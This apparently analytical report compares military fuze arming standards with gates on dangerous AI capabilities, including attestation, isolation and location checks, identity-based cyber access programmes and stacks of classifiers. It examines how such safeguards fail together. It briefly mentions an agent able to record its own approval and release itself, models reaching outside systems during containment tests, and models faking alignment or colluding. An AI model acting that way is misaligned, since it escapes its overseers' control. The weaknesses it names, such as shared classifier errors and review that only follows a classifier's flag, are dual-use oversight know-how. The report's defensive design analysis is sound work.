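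Requiring the computer to report a more extreme environment does not make an arming condition valid. In one condition proposed in Lalbahadur's quiz, the guidance processor confirms an acceleration of 10 g for eight seconds after the signal of intent to launch. No truck or crane could produce that, but the quiz treats the condition as invalid, partly because the fuze does not sense the acceleration directly. Janow allows sensor data to pass through the guidance computer only if the computer leaves the data unaltered. The U.S. Army DEVCOM Armaments Center talk cites guidance from the Army's review board to set the failure probability of software logic at around 100 percent in safety calculations, so the rest of the design must keep the fuze safe without relying on that logic.

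Fowler sorts the signals that an electronic fuze may receive into five types. They differ mainly in how much the fuze can verify.

| Signal that reaches the fuze | What the fuze can verify |
|---|---|
| A simple reading from a sensor | That the reading is within the expected limits |
| A changing signal from a physical process, such as a generator on a turbine engine | That the signal follows the expected course over time |
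| A changing signal that a computer program generates | That the signal has the right form, but not that the event took place |
| A computer-generated signal with coded information from a sensor | That the code is valid, which a faulty computer should be unable to imitate |
| A coded command from another unit that has already checked the conditions | That the command is genuine, but not that the other unit judged correctly |

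Most designers prefer the simple reading, although it contains little to verify, because they can put the sensor inside the fuze and connect it directly. Codes are useful when the sensor has to be outside the fuze. A genuine command can still arrive at the wrong time, and Fowler describes an unresolved argument among engineers over whether this counts as one failure or two. Later guidance from the DoD Fuze Engineering Standardization Working Group, which writes the US fuze standards, allows command arming only when operational needs prevent designers from keeping the safety features together. The services' safety authorities must also agree to it.

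### What an AI gate senses

Most AI gates, such as safeguard classifiers, read text. The user wrote some of this text and may want the gate to open. The model wrote the rest, and the gate exists because developers do not fully trust the model.

For some dangers, text is good evidence. If a reply would itself be harmful, as instructions for making a toxin would be, a classifier that reads the reply examines the dangerous thing directly. The classifier may make mistakes, but it does not depend on anyone's honesty.

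Text is much weaker evidence when the same reply could be harmless or harmful. A bank's security tester and a thief who wants to rob the bank might send identical requests, each claiming that the bank has approved the work. Like the guidance computer's signal, the claim has the right form whether or not the event behind it took place. A better classifier would recognise requests about breaking into networks more reliably, but it could not tell the tester from the thief if they used the same words.

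AI systems that act on their own over many steps also have an equivalent of the thermal battery. If a gate opens when a company's job record shows an approval, and the AI system has permission to edit job records, the system could mistakenly record an approval and release itself. Fowler's advice would be to choose a condition that the system cannot bring about.

Three kinds of check come closer to physical facts. They can establish what software a machine is running, what it is connected to, and roughly where it is.

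### Remote attestation

Remote attestation is cryptographic proof of a distant computer's hardware and software. As the computer starts, a protected part of its hardware calculates a short digital fingerprint of each piece of software the computer loads. Changing even one character of the software changes the fingerprint. To request proof, a verifier sends a new random number. The hardware signs this number and the list of fingerprints with a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip. Because the signed report must include the new number, an old report can't be reused. The verifier then checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with those of approved software.

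This technology is widely used. Server processors from Intel and AMD support it, as do Nvidia's recent data-centre chips for AI. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which launched in 2024, uses it to protect customers. An iPhone sends an AI request only to servers that can prove they are running software from a public list. Meta and Google introduced comparable services in 2025. These services let a customer check a company's machines, but a company could use the same method to check a customer's machine before releasing a dangerous capability to it.

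Attestation can also play a role similar to that of launch-derived energy. Microsoft and Google offer cloud services that release a decryption key only to a machine that has passed attestation. An AI company could encrypt a removable module like the ones Roland and colleagues trained, and send the key only after the machine passes attestation. A copy of the module on any other machine would be useless without the key.

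In Fowler's terms, an attestation report is a coded signal, and its value depends on how well the hardware protects the key. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University showed that someone with physical access to a server could forge reports that passed as genuine. Intel and AMD do not claim to protect against such physical attacks. The weakness matters less when the AI company keeps the machine in its own guarded building than when the machine belongs to the customer.

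Even a perfect attestation report only identifies a program. It can confirm that a machine loaded a certain AI model, but not that the model is safe or what it will do. A fuze senses launch acceleration only once, when the weapon is launched, whereas an approved server passes attestation all day, for every request. A thief who took over an approved customer's account would therefore get through the gate, much as a fuze designed to arm at room temperature would arm in the storeroom.

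### Measured network isolation

An AI company may want to allow a capability only on a machine that has no route to the internet. The simplest way to isolate a machine is to give it no cable and no radio. If some data must pass, operators can install a data diode, whose hardware carries data in only one direction. Companies also limit how much data can leave. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had restricted how fast data could leave the systems that held its most capable model, so that copying the model's parameters would be slow and easier to notice.

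A gate can check isolation by reading a configuration file or by measuring it directly. The file records what somebody intended and may be wrong. In 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic reached real outside systems during tests that should have contained them. Measurement is better evidence. The gate can attempt to connect to outside addresses and confirm that every attempt fails, and separate equipment on the cable can count the data that passes.

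A test for isolation can cover only the routes that someone thought to check, and a failed attempt to connect shows only that one route was closed at one moment. A fuze inspector has one explosive train to check, but a computer may have several network connections, and the other machines it is allowed to contact may have more. A machine with an unplugged cable is also isolated, whoever is using it, so isolation would serve better as one of several arming conditions than as the sign that someone has begun an approved job.

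### Location checks

Location checks have attracted attention because the United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, proposed requiring a way to verify the location of exported chips. In December 2025, Nvidia described optional software that would let data centre operators check the location of its chips.

One method of locating a chip relies on the speed of light. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it and sends it back. No signal travels more than about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the answer returns within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres, since the signal had to go there and back. In practice the limit is tighter, because signals in cables travel at about two-thirds of that speed. Several servers in different places can narrow the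 area further.

This check is the closest of the three to a fuze's environmental stimulus. A slow network or a deliberate delay can make the chip seem further away, but nothing can make it seem nearer than it is, so most errors keep the gate closed. The exception is a stolen key, which could let a different device near the server respond in the chip's place.

The check locates the chip, not the person using it. Companies rent out AI chips over the internet, so a customer on another continent can use a chip that has passed every location check. These checks may therefore help a government find out whether chips have been smuggled, but they are much less useful to a company that wants to know who is asking its model to attack a network.

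### The user's purpose

None of these checks can establish why someone wants the capability. A fuze has the same limit, since a missile fired by mistake accelerates just like one fired on orders, and the fuze arms in both cases. Fuze designers can ignore the reason for the launch because the crew's safety depends on distance from the missile, but the safety of other people's networks depends largely on what the AI company's customer intends.

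The second premise therefore holds for some conditions but not others. A gate can obtain good physical evidence about the machine, including some that a dishonest user would find hard to fake. This evidence could be used to stop a stolen model from working elsewhere, or to keep a capability inside one building. But the gate still depends on records and people's judgement to establish the purpose of the work.

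A company can sometimes make the customer's purpose matter less by running the capability on an isolated copy of the customer's network, where even a dishonest customer could not attack anyone directly. But the customer would still see the results, and could use a flaw found in widely used software to attack other machines that run it.

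## Conditions met by human action

To judge why a customer wants a dangerous capability, AI companies ask for actions that suggest a good reason, such as showing a passport or signing a declaration. Fuze designers have also had to decide how much a person's action should count. Under MIL-STD-1316, a person's action can meet at most one of the two conditions every fuze needs to arm. A separate standard, for charges that soldiers place by hand, lets actions meet both.

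### Manual arming

MIL-STD-1316 bans the manual arming of an assembled fuze without giving a reason, but the reason is easy to infer. People assemble, inspect, load and sometimes unload munitions before launch, all within range of the explosion. Fowler advises choosing an arming stimulus that occurs only at launch, such as a missile's acceleration. If people could arm a fuze by hand, the stimulus would be present throughout the weapon's life, including in the magazine, where people work every day. The arming delay would also lose its purpose if a person standing next to the munition could bypass it.

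The ban applies even to careful crews, because an armourer who wrongly believed he was making a fuze safe might open every lock on it, however many it had.

People may still operate some safety features. For example, a crew might remove a pin before loading, as long as the fuze cannot arm until it senses the launch. *MIL-STD-1316E* requires designers to minimize the chance that someone will operate such a feature by accident.

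### Commitment to launch

A crew's launch action must irreversibly commit the munition to launch. This rule guards against leaving a lock open after a cancelled launch. Suppose that pressing a button opened the first lock several seconds before the motor ignited, and the captain then called off the launch. Unless someone noticed the open lock and reset it, the missile would return to the magazine with only one safety feature working, and a single accident could arm it.

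If nobody can stop the launch, the lock opens only on a missile that is about to leave, so the signal reflects the launch itself much more than the crew's intent. In Fowler's example of a fuze that uses airflow in flight, electrical power at launch releases the first lock, and air pressure releases the second.

A committed launch can still fail, so no crew action can replace the condition that the fuze senses after the munition starts to move. Similarly, according to Janow, the Army's review board prefers that the fuze in a shell that bursts on command at a chosen point accept the command only after sensing the launch.

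The system that ignites a rocket motor causes the launch, so it cannot wait for the launch before arming and has less to sense. *MIL-STD-1901A*, which covers ignition systems, therefore gives more weight to human intent and lets arming begin after either a valid launch or "confirmation of the launch intent". But it requires designers to delay arming for as long as operations allow and to use environmental forces wherever possible.

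### Munitions that people place or throw

Hand-emplaced ordnance is any munition that a person places or throws by hand. *MIL-STD-1911A* defines it as requiring the user to act both to start the munition and to achieve safe separation from it. For example, a soldier who sets a demolition charge against a bridge has to walk away from the charge.

The foreword to the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-1911A* says that hand-emplaced ordnance combines the safety of manual operations with a need for very high reliability. It also encourages designers to use safety systems that meet MIL-STD-1316 when they can. Human action is therefore a fallback for weapons that have no launch for a fuze to sense.

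Both standards require at least two independent safety features and favor arming energy that becomes available only when someone uses the weapon. They differ mainly in what the safety features respond to.

| Subject | Launched munitions, MIL-STD-1316E | Hand-emplaced ordnance, MIL-STD-1911A |
|---|---|---|
| Arming by hand | Forbidden once the fuze is assembled | Normal, since the user starts the process |
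| What releases the two safety features | Stimuli from two different environments | Two different actions |
| Order | The rule on safety features sets none, though Fowler recommends one | The user must perform the actions in a specific sequence |
| Role of human action | At most one condition, and only if it irreversibly commits the munition to launch | Both conditions |
| Start of the arming delay | Launch | Final commitment to arming |
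| Safe separation | The munition travels away from the crew | The user moves away from the munition |
| Failure rate before arming | At most one in a million | Less than one in a million until someone intentionally starts arming |

Requiring different actions in a set order protects well against accidents that involve no user. If a charge falls off a truck, the fall might mimic one of these actions, but it is unlikely to mimic two different ones in the right order. The sequence also guards against slips, because a soldier who catches one control on his clothing has not armed the charge.

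Requiring two different actions gives much less protection against a mistaken decision. A soldier who has misread the map can perform both actions correctly and arm the charge in the wrong place. Some controls on nuclear weapons require different people to act, but *MIL-STD-1911A* requires only different actions, so one mistaken person can meet both conditions. Launch acceleration and air pressure do not depend on anyone's beliefs in this way.

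The link between arming and distance is also weaker for a placed charge than for a missile. A missile's fuze can verify from the acceleration that the missile has left the launcher. A timer on a placed charge measures only how long the soldier has had to leave, so it keeps running even if he breaks his ankle and is still beside the charge.

With approval from the safety authority, the standard also permits designers to replace the arming delay with a firing-control delay, in which the charge arms first and a control then holds back the firing signal for a time. The user is still close to an armed munition during that time, so the standard requires an arming delay wherever one is feasible.

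### OpenAI's access programmes

AI companies have adopted a similar arrangement for customers who defend computer networks. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) describes the general approach, in which a company blocks most users' requests for help with tasks that could serve either attack or defence, such as writing a program to show that a flaw can be exploited. The company allows these requests from researchers it has identified, and monitors what they do.

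OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*, the programme began with automated identity checks and later added tiers for people who gave further proof that they were defenders. It is now called Daybreak Access and has two tiers, Blue and Red. Approved customers get fewer refusals from some general models, and some customers also get specialised cybersecurity models.

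An individual who wants Blue access needs an eligible paid plan, stronger account security and a hardware security key. The key is a small device holding a secret that nobody can copy. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that applicants must also pass a government ID check and know-your-customer checks, like those a bank makes on a new client. OpenAI gave existing individual users until 1 October 2026 to meet the security requirements, according to its Daybreak support page.

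Organisations apply through a form. One representative describes the organisation and its planned use, certifies that the answers are accurate, and confirms that they have the authority to sign. The representative then passes an identity check, which also covers basic company information. The terms OpenAI publishes with the form restrict the customer to legitimate, defensive and authorised security work by its own staff. A separate government tier limits use to an approved government mission, environment or protected infrastructure.

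Red requires a separate approval. Only customers with Red get fewer refusals from GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026. Customers with Blue get the model's standard safeguards, though OpenAI says it is working to reduce refusals for them too. GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model, requires Red, a further approval for that model, and a connection from an approved internet address.

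| Access | Conditions | Who verifies or authorises | Can one person meet several? | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue, individual | Identity, paid plan, account security and hardware key | OpenAI | Yes, all of them | Approval can lapse if the plan or security setup no longer qualifies |
| Blue, organisation | Application form, identity check, company information and activation | OpenAI approves the customer, whose own administrators choose the users | Yes, because one person submits the form and may also be an administrator | OpenAI may suspend or end access at its sole discretion |
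| Red, including reduced refusals on Astra | Separate approval and activation | The same | Yes, within the customer's organisation | The same |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Red, approval for the model and an approved internet address | OpenAI, then the customer's administrators | Yes, within the customer's organisation | The same |

Red access through OpenAI's programming interface requires three actions in order: OpenAI approves the organisation, an owner of the organisation's account turns on the access level for a particular project, and the user selects that level in the request. If the user omits the setting for GPT-6.1 Terra, another model that requires Red, the standard safeguards apply. These requirements are very close to the rule in MIL-STD-1911A, except that a soldier with a charge doesn't need approval from an outside organisation.

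But several of these conditions depend on the same form, in which one person certifies the organisation's identity, its purpose and the representative's authority. The identity check confirms who that person is. It cannot confirm, for example, that a bank has agreed to a test of its network, so the promise to do only authorised work remains unverified. OpenAI acknowledges that the measures will not prevent all misuse, and it keeps some safeguards in place even for approved customers.

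The hardware key comes closest to an environmental stimulus. OpenAI checks signed information from the key about the key's model, and a thief with only a stolen password cannot produce the key. A gate can also directly observe the approved internet address for GPT-6 Cyber. Both make it harder for an outsider to use a customer's account, but neither shows what the customer plans to do.

OpenAI found a technical issue in its verification process, removed access from the affected individual Blue accounts, and asked their holders to apply again. The company does not describe the issue, so it is unclear whether any unsuitable person had received access. OpenAI could withdraw the approvals, whereas a crew cannot put the locks back on a missile in flight. But withdrawal only stops further use, and a customer who has already learned of a flaw in someone's network keeps that knowledge.

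### Anthropic's Fable and Mythos

After the restricted early release of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic released one model under two names in September 2026. The two versions, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, have different levels of safeguards.

The two products share a model and differ in their safeguards, whereas removing a module of dangerous knowledge would change what the model knows. Protection depends on who can use the less restricted version, and a mistaken approval or a stolen account could give the wrong person access. If customers use the model over the internet and have no copy of their own, Anthropic can in principle withdraw access later.

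### Why approval is weaker than commitment

These programmes resemble MIL-STD-1911A more than MIL-STD-1316 because people meet most of the conditions through actions or statements. They also lack an equivalent of the irreversible launch signal. Sending that signal launches the missile, so a crew cannot send it and then use the missile for something else. But a customer can sign a form about defending a hospital's network and, a month later, ask the model about a different network.

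OpenAI's terms discourage such a change of purpose. Customers must report changes to what they wrote on the form, and most must compensate OpenAI if misuse of their access leads to claims from other people. This gives an established security firm a good reason to comply, but it would do little to restrain someone with no assets who had set up a company only to obtain access.

An AI company could get better evidence by checking the target as well as the customer. Before a test, it could ask the network's owner to publish a random code at an address that only the owner controls. Companies that issue website security certificates already use similar checks. The code would show that someone in control of that address had agreed to the test, and the company could then limit the model to that network. The check would not help with research on widely used software, whose flaws extend beyond any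 one network.

### Wybitul's proposal

In *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, Wybitul (2025) proposed matching the strictness of verification to the risk of the information. As with the bank's security tester and the thief, a question about how antibodies recognise a virus may come from a vaccine researcher or from someone planning harm. Wybitul argues that a model cannot safely rely on the rest of the conversation to tell them apart, because the user can make up the context.

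Under the proposal, experts would divide a subject into categories. In the biology example, basic knowledge is open to everyone, some laboratory methods require an identity check, and the riskiest material requires a biosafety certificate. The system would classify each answer as the model produced it, then check whether the user had the right credential. If not, it could refuse and name the missing verification. In uncertain cases, it might keep a more detailed log or review the answer before releasing it.

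The classification could come from a separate safeguard classifier or from the model's own structure. Wybitul suggests storing each sensitive subject in its own module, much as Roland and colleagues did, and checking the user's authorisation whenever the model activates one. A user who stopped the module from activating would also lose the knowledge in it. When Wybitul described this version, it was still theoretical, and nobody had tested any of the proposed methods for sorting answers into these risk categories.

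Wybitul makes different arguments for two uses of the system. One is to give verified users answers that the model now refuses to give anyone. Wybitul calls this a strict improvement in usefulness, since users who do not want to verify themselves are no worse off. This use need not reduce safety if the checks deter the overwhelming majority of would-be attackers. But the model previously refused attackers too, so if false credentials are easy to obtain, the new system is less safe than the refusals it replaces.

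The other use is to require verification for answers that anyone can now get. This would hinder people who collect harmful knowledge through a series of ordinary-looking questions, but it would also inconvenience honest users. Wybitul estimates that verification would affect at most 0.85 percent of queries, even if every question about pathogens required it. For comparison, Anthropic's classifiers wrongly refused about 0.5 percent. The average understates the burden on biologists, who might encounter the requirement in much of their work, but a one-time check would burden them little if it was quick and reliable.

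The proposal creates a privacy problem because it links real names to what people ask. A leak could expose a company's unpublished research, and a government could demand the records. Wybitul recommends clear privacy policies and tools for studying usage that protect individual users. These would reduce the danger but not remove it, because the identity check is partly meant to let investigators trace a user after an incident. An AI company could store names separately from questions and require two officials to approve any attempt to link them.

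Verification can also exclude people who have done nothing wrong. Some countries may not issue the necessary certificate, and an independent researcher may have no institution to vouch for her. OpenAI's programme is unavailable in some regions and closed to applicants under 18. Wybitul suggests working with regional authorities and offering manual approval in the meantime. This would help, but reviewers would have to judge unfamiliar documents and might find it harder to recognise a false application.

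False identity is the more serious problem for the second premise, and Wybitul does not list it among the limitations. The proposal assumes that credentials are hard to fabricate. That is reasonable for a biosafety certificate if the company confirms it with the issuing body, but less so for a photograph of a passport. A hardware key helps protect an approved account from theft, but if the applicant used a false name, OpenAI would be protecting an impostor's account.

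A qualified scientist with a harmful plan could pass every identity check honestly, just as a soldier could arm a charge correctly in the wrong place. Wybitul would reply that identity checks deter misuse by leaving a record. This should work on people with careers to lose, but it would have less effect on someone who expects to be out of reach of the police.

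## Independence between safety features

The third premise of the AI argument is that the gates fail independently. Under *MIL-STD-1316E*, an independent safety feature keeps its integrity whether the others function or malfunction. The definition covers normal function as well as malfunction because the first lock opens in every normal launch, and the second must then hold as firmly as before.

Janow, describing the Army review board's rules, words the definition slightly differently: the "failure or subversion" of one feature must not affect how the others perform. Subversion presumably includes bypassing a feature that still works. The board also requires independent features to sense different environments, so it does not accept velocity and acceleration as a pair.

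The board forbids a "lock on a lock" in electronic fuzes. The mechanical equivalent would be a second lock that holds the first lock shut but does not touch the barrier. If the first lock breaks, the second cannot hold the barrier in place.

### One failure or several

Fowler illustrates a single-point failure with a barrier that a spring pulls towards the armed position. Only one lock holds the barrier back, so the fuze arms if that lock fails. With a second lock, one failure no longer arms the fuze, but both locks may still fail together.

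The draft of Revision F that Janow presented in 2012 distinguishes between two similar engineering terms for such failures. In a common-cause failure, one cause makes two or more components fail, even if they fail in different ways, as when a fire melts one lock and cracks another. In a common-mode failure, two or more components fail in the same way, even if the causes differ, as when one switch sticks because of corrosion and another because of a manufacturing defect.

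Common-cause failures threaten independence more than common-mode failures do, since two switches that stick for unrelated reasons have failed separately. Older documents do not distinguish between the terms. Revision E forbids designs susceptible to "common-mode failures", and Fowler uses that term for several failures with one cause, which he considers as bad as a single-point failure. The draft of Revision F instead told designers to minimize the potential for common-cause failures.

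This rule covers a case that the definition of independence misses. Suppose two identical plastic locks soften at the same temperature. Neither lock affects the other, so they meet the definition, but a fire would open both.

### A stray voltage and a shared housing

Fowler's main example of a shared failure is an electronic safety and arming device that receives three signals from the missile, indicating that the missile has power, that the crew intends to launch, and that the missile has made its first manoeuvre. Each signal is a steady voltage on its own wire, at 28, 15 and 10 volts. If a stray 28 volts reaches the input wires, the device may respond as though it had sensed both of the environments it requires, even though the signals seem to be evidence of separate events.

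The events in this example may well be independent, but the device detects them through signals that all take the same simple form, and one fault can imitate more than one of these signals. A reviewer who checked only the list of arming conditions would miss this weakness.

Fowler's other example is mechanical. Two locks may respond to different conditions and share no moving parts, but both are attached to the same housing, so if the housing fails, both locks fail. Fowler concludes that "total independence is not possible". He tells designers to compare the features' physical separation, their arming stimuli, the parts and methods used to build them, and the type of energy they use.

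Some sharing results from other safety rules. Fowler and the draft of Revision F both favour keeping every safety feature inside one device, away from false outside signals, but the features then share a housing. The compromise seems reasonable, since engineers can strengthen and test a housing, while listing every source of a stray signal is much harder.

### How fuze designers separate safety features

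The most effective way to make safety features independent is to base them on different physical principles, such as acceleration and airflow, so that one accident is unlikely to unlock both, even if the same factory made them.

Electronic fuzes also use switches that fail in different ways. A static switch closes once and stays closed, and one of its two main failures is sticking closed. The Navy guidance that Fowler cites therefore requires two static switches in place of one mechanical lock. A dynamic switch has to keep operating for the firing circuit to charge, so charging should stop if the switch sticks in either position. According to Janow, the fourth edition of the NATO fuze standard made two static switches and one dynamic switch mandatory, and the Army's guidelines don't allow any single signal to enable both static switches.

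The Army also requires designers to physically split the circuit controlling these switches into at least two parts, so that no single part can arm the fuze alone. Heat, shock or an electrical fault must not be able to bridge the division. The draft of Revision F called for at least two separate logic devices. US guidance on such devices recommends independent timers built with different technologies, so that one fault does not end the arming delay early.

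The draft also isolated arming control from the munition's other functions. If designers cannot separate a component from the safety features, that component counts as part of the fuze and must meet the fuze standard, even if it is software. The designers must also justify the exception to the reviewers. This gives manufacturers a good reason to keep navigation software, for example, separate from the safety features.

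Every fuze design has at least one single point of failure, because at some moment during arming only one element still keeps the fuze unarmed. MIL-STD-1316E therefore confines single points of failure to the end of the arming delay, when a failure would do the crew least harm.

Reviewers want evidence that the separation between safety features works. Janow lists "subverted safety testing" among the draft's requirements. In this testing, engineers disable a safety feature and check whether the others still keep the fuze safe.

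### Programs written by separate teams

Software engineers have also tried to get independence through N-version programming, in which several teams write a program from the same requirements, and the computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. The method assumes that separate teams make different mistakes.

Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in their 1986 study, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities each wrote a program for a simple missile defence system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The problem came from an aerospace company, and Knight and Leveson corrected ambiguities in its requirements that an earlier experiment had exposed. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with one another. Each had 15 sets of sample data for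 finding errors, and each program then had to pass 200 random tests. Every program got a different set of tests so that the tests would not filter out the same faults.

The experiment produced 27 programs, nine from the University of Virginia and 18 from the University of California, Irvine. Knight and Leveson ran each one on a million further random tests and compared its results with a reference program's. The reference program had already undergone several million tests. A program failed a test if any of its 241 results differed from the reference or if it stopped with an error.

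Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9 percent of the tests, and six of those never failed. But the programs failed together substantially more often than independence predicts, and on some tests eight failed at once. If failures were independent, the chance of eight programs failing together on any of the million tests would be less than one in ten billion, even at the highest failure rates these figures allow. Ganssle, who edits a newsletter on embedded systems, quotes the experimenters' conclusion that the assumption of independence has to be rejected at the 99 percent confidence level for this particular problem.

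Knight and Leveson asked the programmers which parts of the problem had been hardest, and the answers were surprisingly similar. If some inputs are difficult for everyone, programs will fail together on them even though no program affects another. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) reports that later work by the same team traced most of the shared failures to a few categories of fault.

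The experiment was limited because most of the programmers had only a few months of work experience, and they all solved the same problem in the same programming language. Some supporters of N-version programming criticised it, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of the criticism misdescribed their work. Their main finding has stood up fairly well. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in how programmers work would do little to prevent the faults behind shared failures. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* describes a partial replication by Hatton, on a different problem, that also found no independence.

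Hatton later showed that several versions can still be usefully more reliable than one, even when their failures are related. But Knight and Leveson's result means that an engineer may not assume how much the extra versions help. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that testing cannot settle the question for the most critical systems either, because experiments cannot establish independence at the extremely low failure rates such systems need.

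The 27 programs all received the same data and solved the same problem, so a difficult case was difficult for all of them. A pair of fuze locks, by contrast, can sense different physical conditions, such as acceleration and airflow. Separate authors provide less independence than separate evidence, and most AI gates have only separate authors or neither.

### Shared errors in language models

Language models have even more in common than the students did, since companies train them on much of the same text with similar methods. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often different models make the same mistake. It used existing results from two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where both models in a pair were wrong.

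| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both were wrong | Expected from random wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60 percent | 33 percent |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42 percent | 13 percent |

Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, as did models with the same architecture. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, sharing a company added about 7 percentage points to the agreement rate, and sharing an architecture added about 8. More accurate models also agreed more often on wrong answers, even after the researchers controlled for company and architecture. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two.

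Random guessing is a low baseline for agreement because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. People would probably also agree on them more often than chance predicts. The figures also show only that two models tend to make the same mistake when both are wrong, but someone combining gates needs to know how often both fail on the same request.

A hiring simulation in the same study comes closer to that question. Kim and colleagues had language models rank job applicants for up to 20 firms, each of which interviewed its top quarter. If 20 firms chose at random, only about 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20 percent got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuited to the job, so the gap can't be attributed entirely to shared error. Still, applicants had far fewer than 20 independent chances.

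Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built a measure that allows for accuracy. Two models that are each right 90 percent of the time will often both be right, even if their errors are unrelated. They will both be right on 81 percent of questions and both wrong on 1 percent, so their results should match on 82 percent. An earlier measure, which Goel and colleagues extended, compares the actual match with this expected one:

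similarity = (observed match − expected match) / (1 − expected match)

If the two models' results actually match on 91 percent of questions, the similarity is 0.09 divided by 0.18, or 0.5. Independent models would score 0, and the maximum is 1. The new measure, called CAPA, also treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for each model's confidence in every option.

The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of this trend, which was stronger in models trained to follow instructions. Models have improved a great deal since, so if the trend has continued, today's models share more of their mistakes than the models in the study did.

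Goel and colleagues also tested models as judges, a role closer to that of an output classifier. Nine models marked written answers from 39 models without seeing the correct solutions. Every judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, with an average correlation of 0.84 between marks and similarity. This was partly because the more similar models also tended to be more accurate. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, so a judge that shares a model's misunderstanding will tend to approve the resulting answer.

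Both studies used questions with known answers, and neither tested safeguards against dangerous requests. A classifier trained for one narrow task may make quite different mistakes from a general model. The studies are good evidence against assuming that gates from different companies fail independently, but they cannot give the failure rate of any particular pair.

Goel and colleagues mention that researchers had proposed unlearning as a complement to refusal training, but that later work found the two had similar effects on a model. A developer who used both and counted them as two safety features might have something closer to one.

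### Failure modes that alignment techniques share

Alignment techniques are methods for making AI systems behave as people intend. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) examined how far seven of these techniques depend on the same conditions. They took their framework from defence in depth, the practice of using several protections so that one can fail without disaster.

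For each technique, they considered seven conditions that might make it fail:

- The technique costs too much for companies to adopt it.
- AI capabilities become extreme or advance in sudden jumps.
- A model learns early in training to pretend to be aligned.
- AI systems collude with one another.
- Training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general.
- Judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
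- A model behaves well in training but carries the wrong lesson into new situations.

Three techniques turned out to have very similar weaknesses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and training rewards the kind they prefer. A second technique replaces many of the human ratings with ratings from an AI that follows written rules. In the third, weak-to-strong generalization, a less capable supervisor trains a more capable model. Dung and Mai judged that the same five conditions could undermine all three, and that collusion could also undermine the two that involve an AI supervisor. None of the three is vulnerable to high cost, which helps explain why companies find them attractive.

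The more distinctive techniques are harder to use. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, which may expose a deceptive model. Representation engineering finds and changes the patterns inside a model that correspond to ideas such as honesty. Dung and Mai suggest that the two together could cover nearly all seven conditions, although both could fail if the model generalized wrongly to new situations. But they know of no highly capable general system that uses debate, and it is uncertain whether it would fit into current training methods.

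Dung and Mai's analysis is theoretical, and they call it exploratory. Their table and text disagree on a few entries. They also count a condition as a failure mode if it gives a technique a non-negligible chance of failing, so two techniques with the same failure mode might still fail at different times. Their argument still supports prioritizing safeguards that fail under different conditions. A mediocre safeguard that fails in unusual circumstances may add more to a stack than a good one that shares the weaknesses of the rest.

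### A typical stack of AI gates

The same analysis applies to the gates on a dangerous capability. Suppose a company trains its model to refuse dangerous requests, uses one classifier to screen each request and another to screen each reply, and has staff review customers' accounts. That makes four gates, but they may have a good deal in common.

| What the gates may share | Gates affected | How one fault could reach several gates |
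|---|---|---|
| Training data | Refusal and both classifiers | The examples leave out a dangerous topic, so none of the three learns to recognise it |
| Base model | Refusal and both classifiers | All three misunderstand the same technical language |
| Text | Refusal and both classifiers | A harmful request and its reply both look like ordinary work |
| Operator | All four | The company's policy wrongly lists a topic as harmless |
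| Infrastructure | All four | One wrong setting switches off several gates |

Text resembles the steady voltage in Fowler's example. The refusal training, the input classifier and the output classifier may check for different things, but they all rely on text. If that text misrepresents the purpose of the work, all three gates receive the same false information.

Trained refusal and the input classifier are probably the least independent pair. Both respond to the same request, and the company may have built them from the same base model and examples. The input and output classifiers are somewhat more independent, because a request can look harmless when its reply does not. The same is true of refusal and the output classifier. If the model misjudges a request and writes out a dangerous procedure, the output classifier can still examine the procedure. Examining the reply helps less in network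 security, where the same reply may be useful to both a tester and an attacker.

Account review and the output classifier are the most nearly independent pair, provided that the review uses evidence from outside the conversation. A reviewer can check a company register whatever the wording of a request, and a classifier can recognise a dangerous reply without information about the customer. But if staff review only accounts that a classifier has flagged, the arrangement is close to the "lock on a lock" that the Army forbids, because a request that gets past the classifier also escapes the reviewer.

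The company could make this pair more independent by reviewing every customer before granting access and then checking a random sample of accounts, whether or not a classifier had flagged them. Reviewers should also not rely on a summary from the model they are checking, or from a closely related model, given what Goel and colleagues found about models used as judges.

The company could build the classifiers on different base models and have separate teams write the training examples. The results on programs and language models suggest that this would help only modestly. Letting the output classifier read the reply without the request might do more, because a misleading explanation in the request could not influence it directly. But the classifier would lose context that sometimes shows a reply to be harmless, so it would probably block more honest customers.

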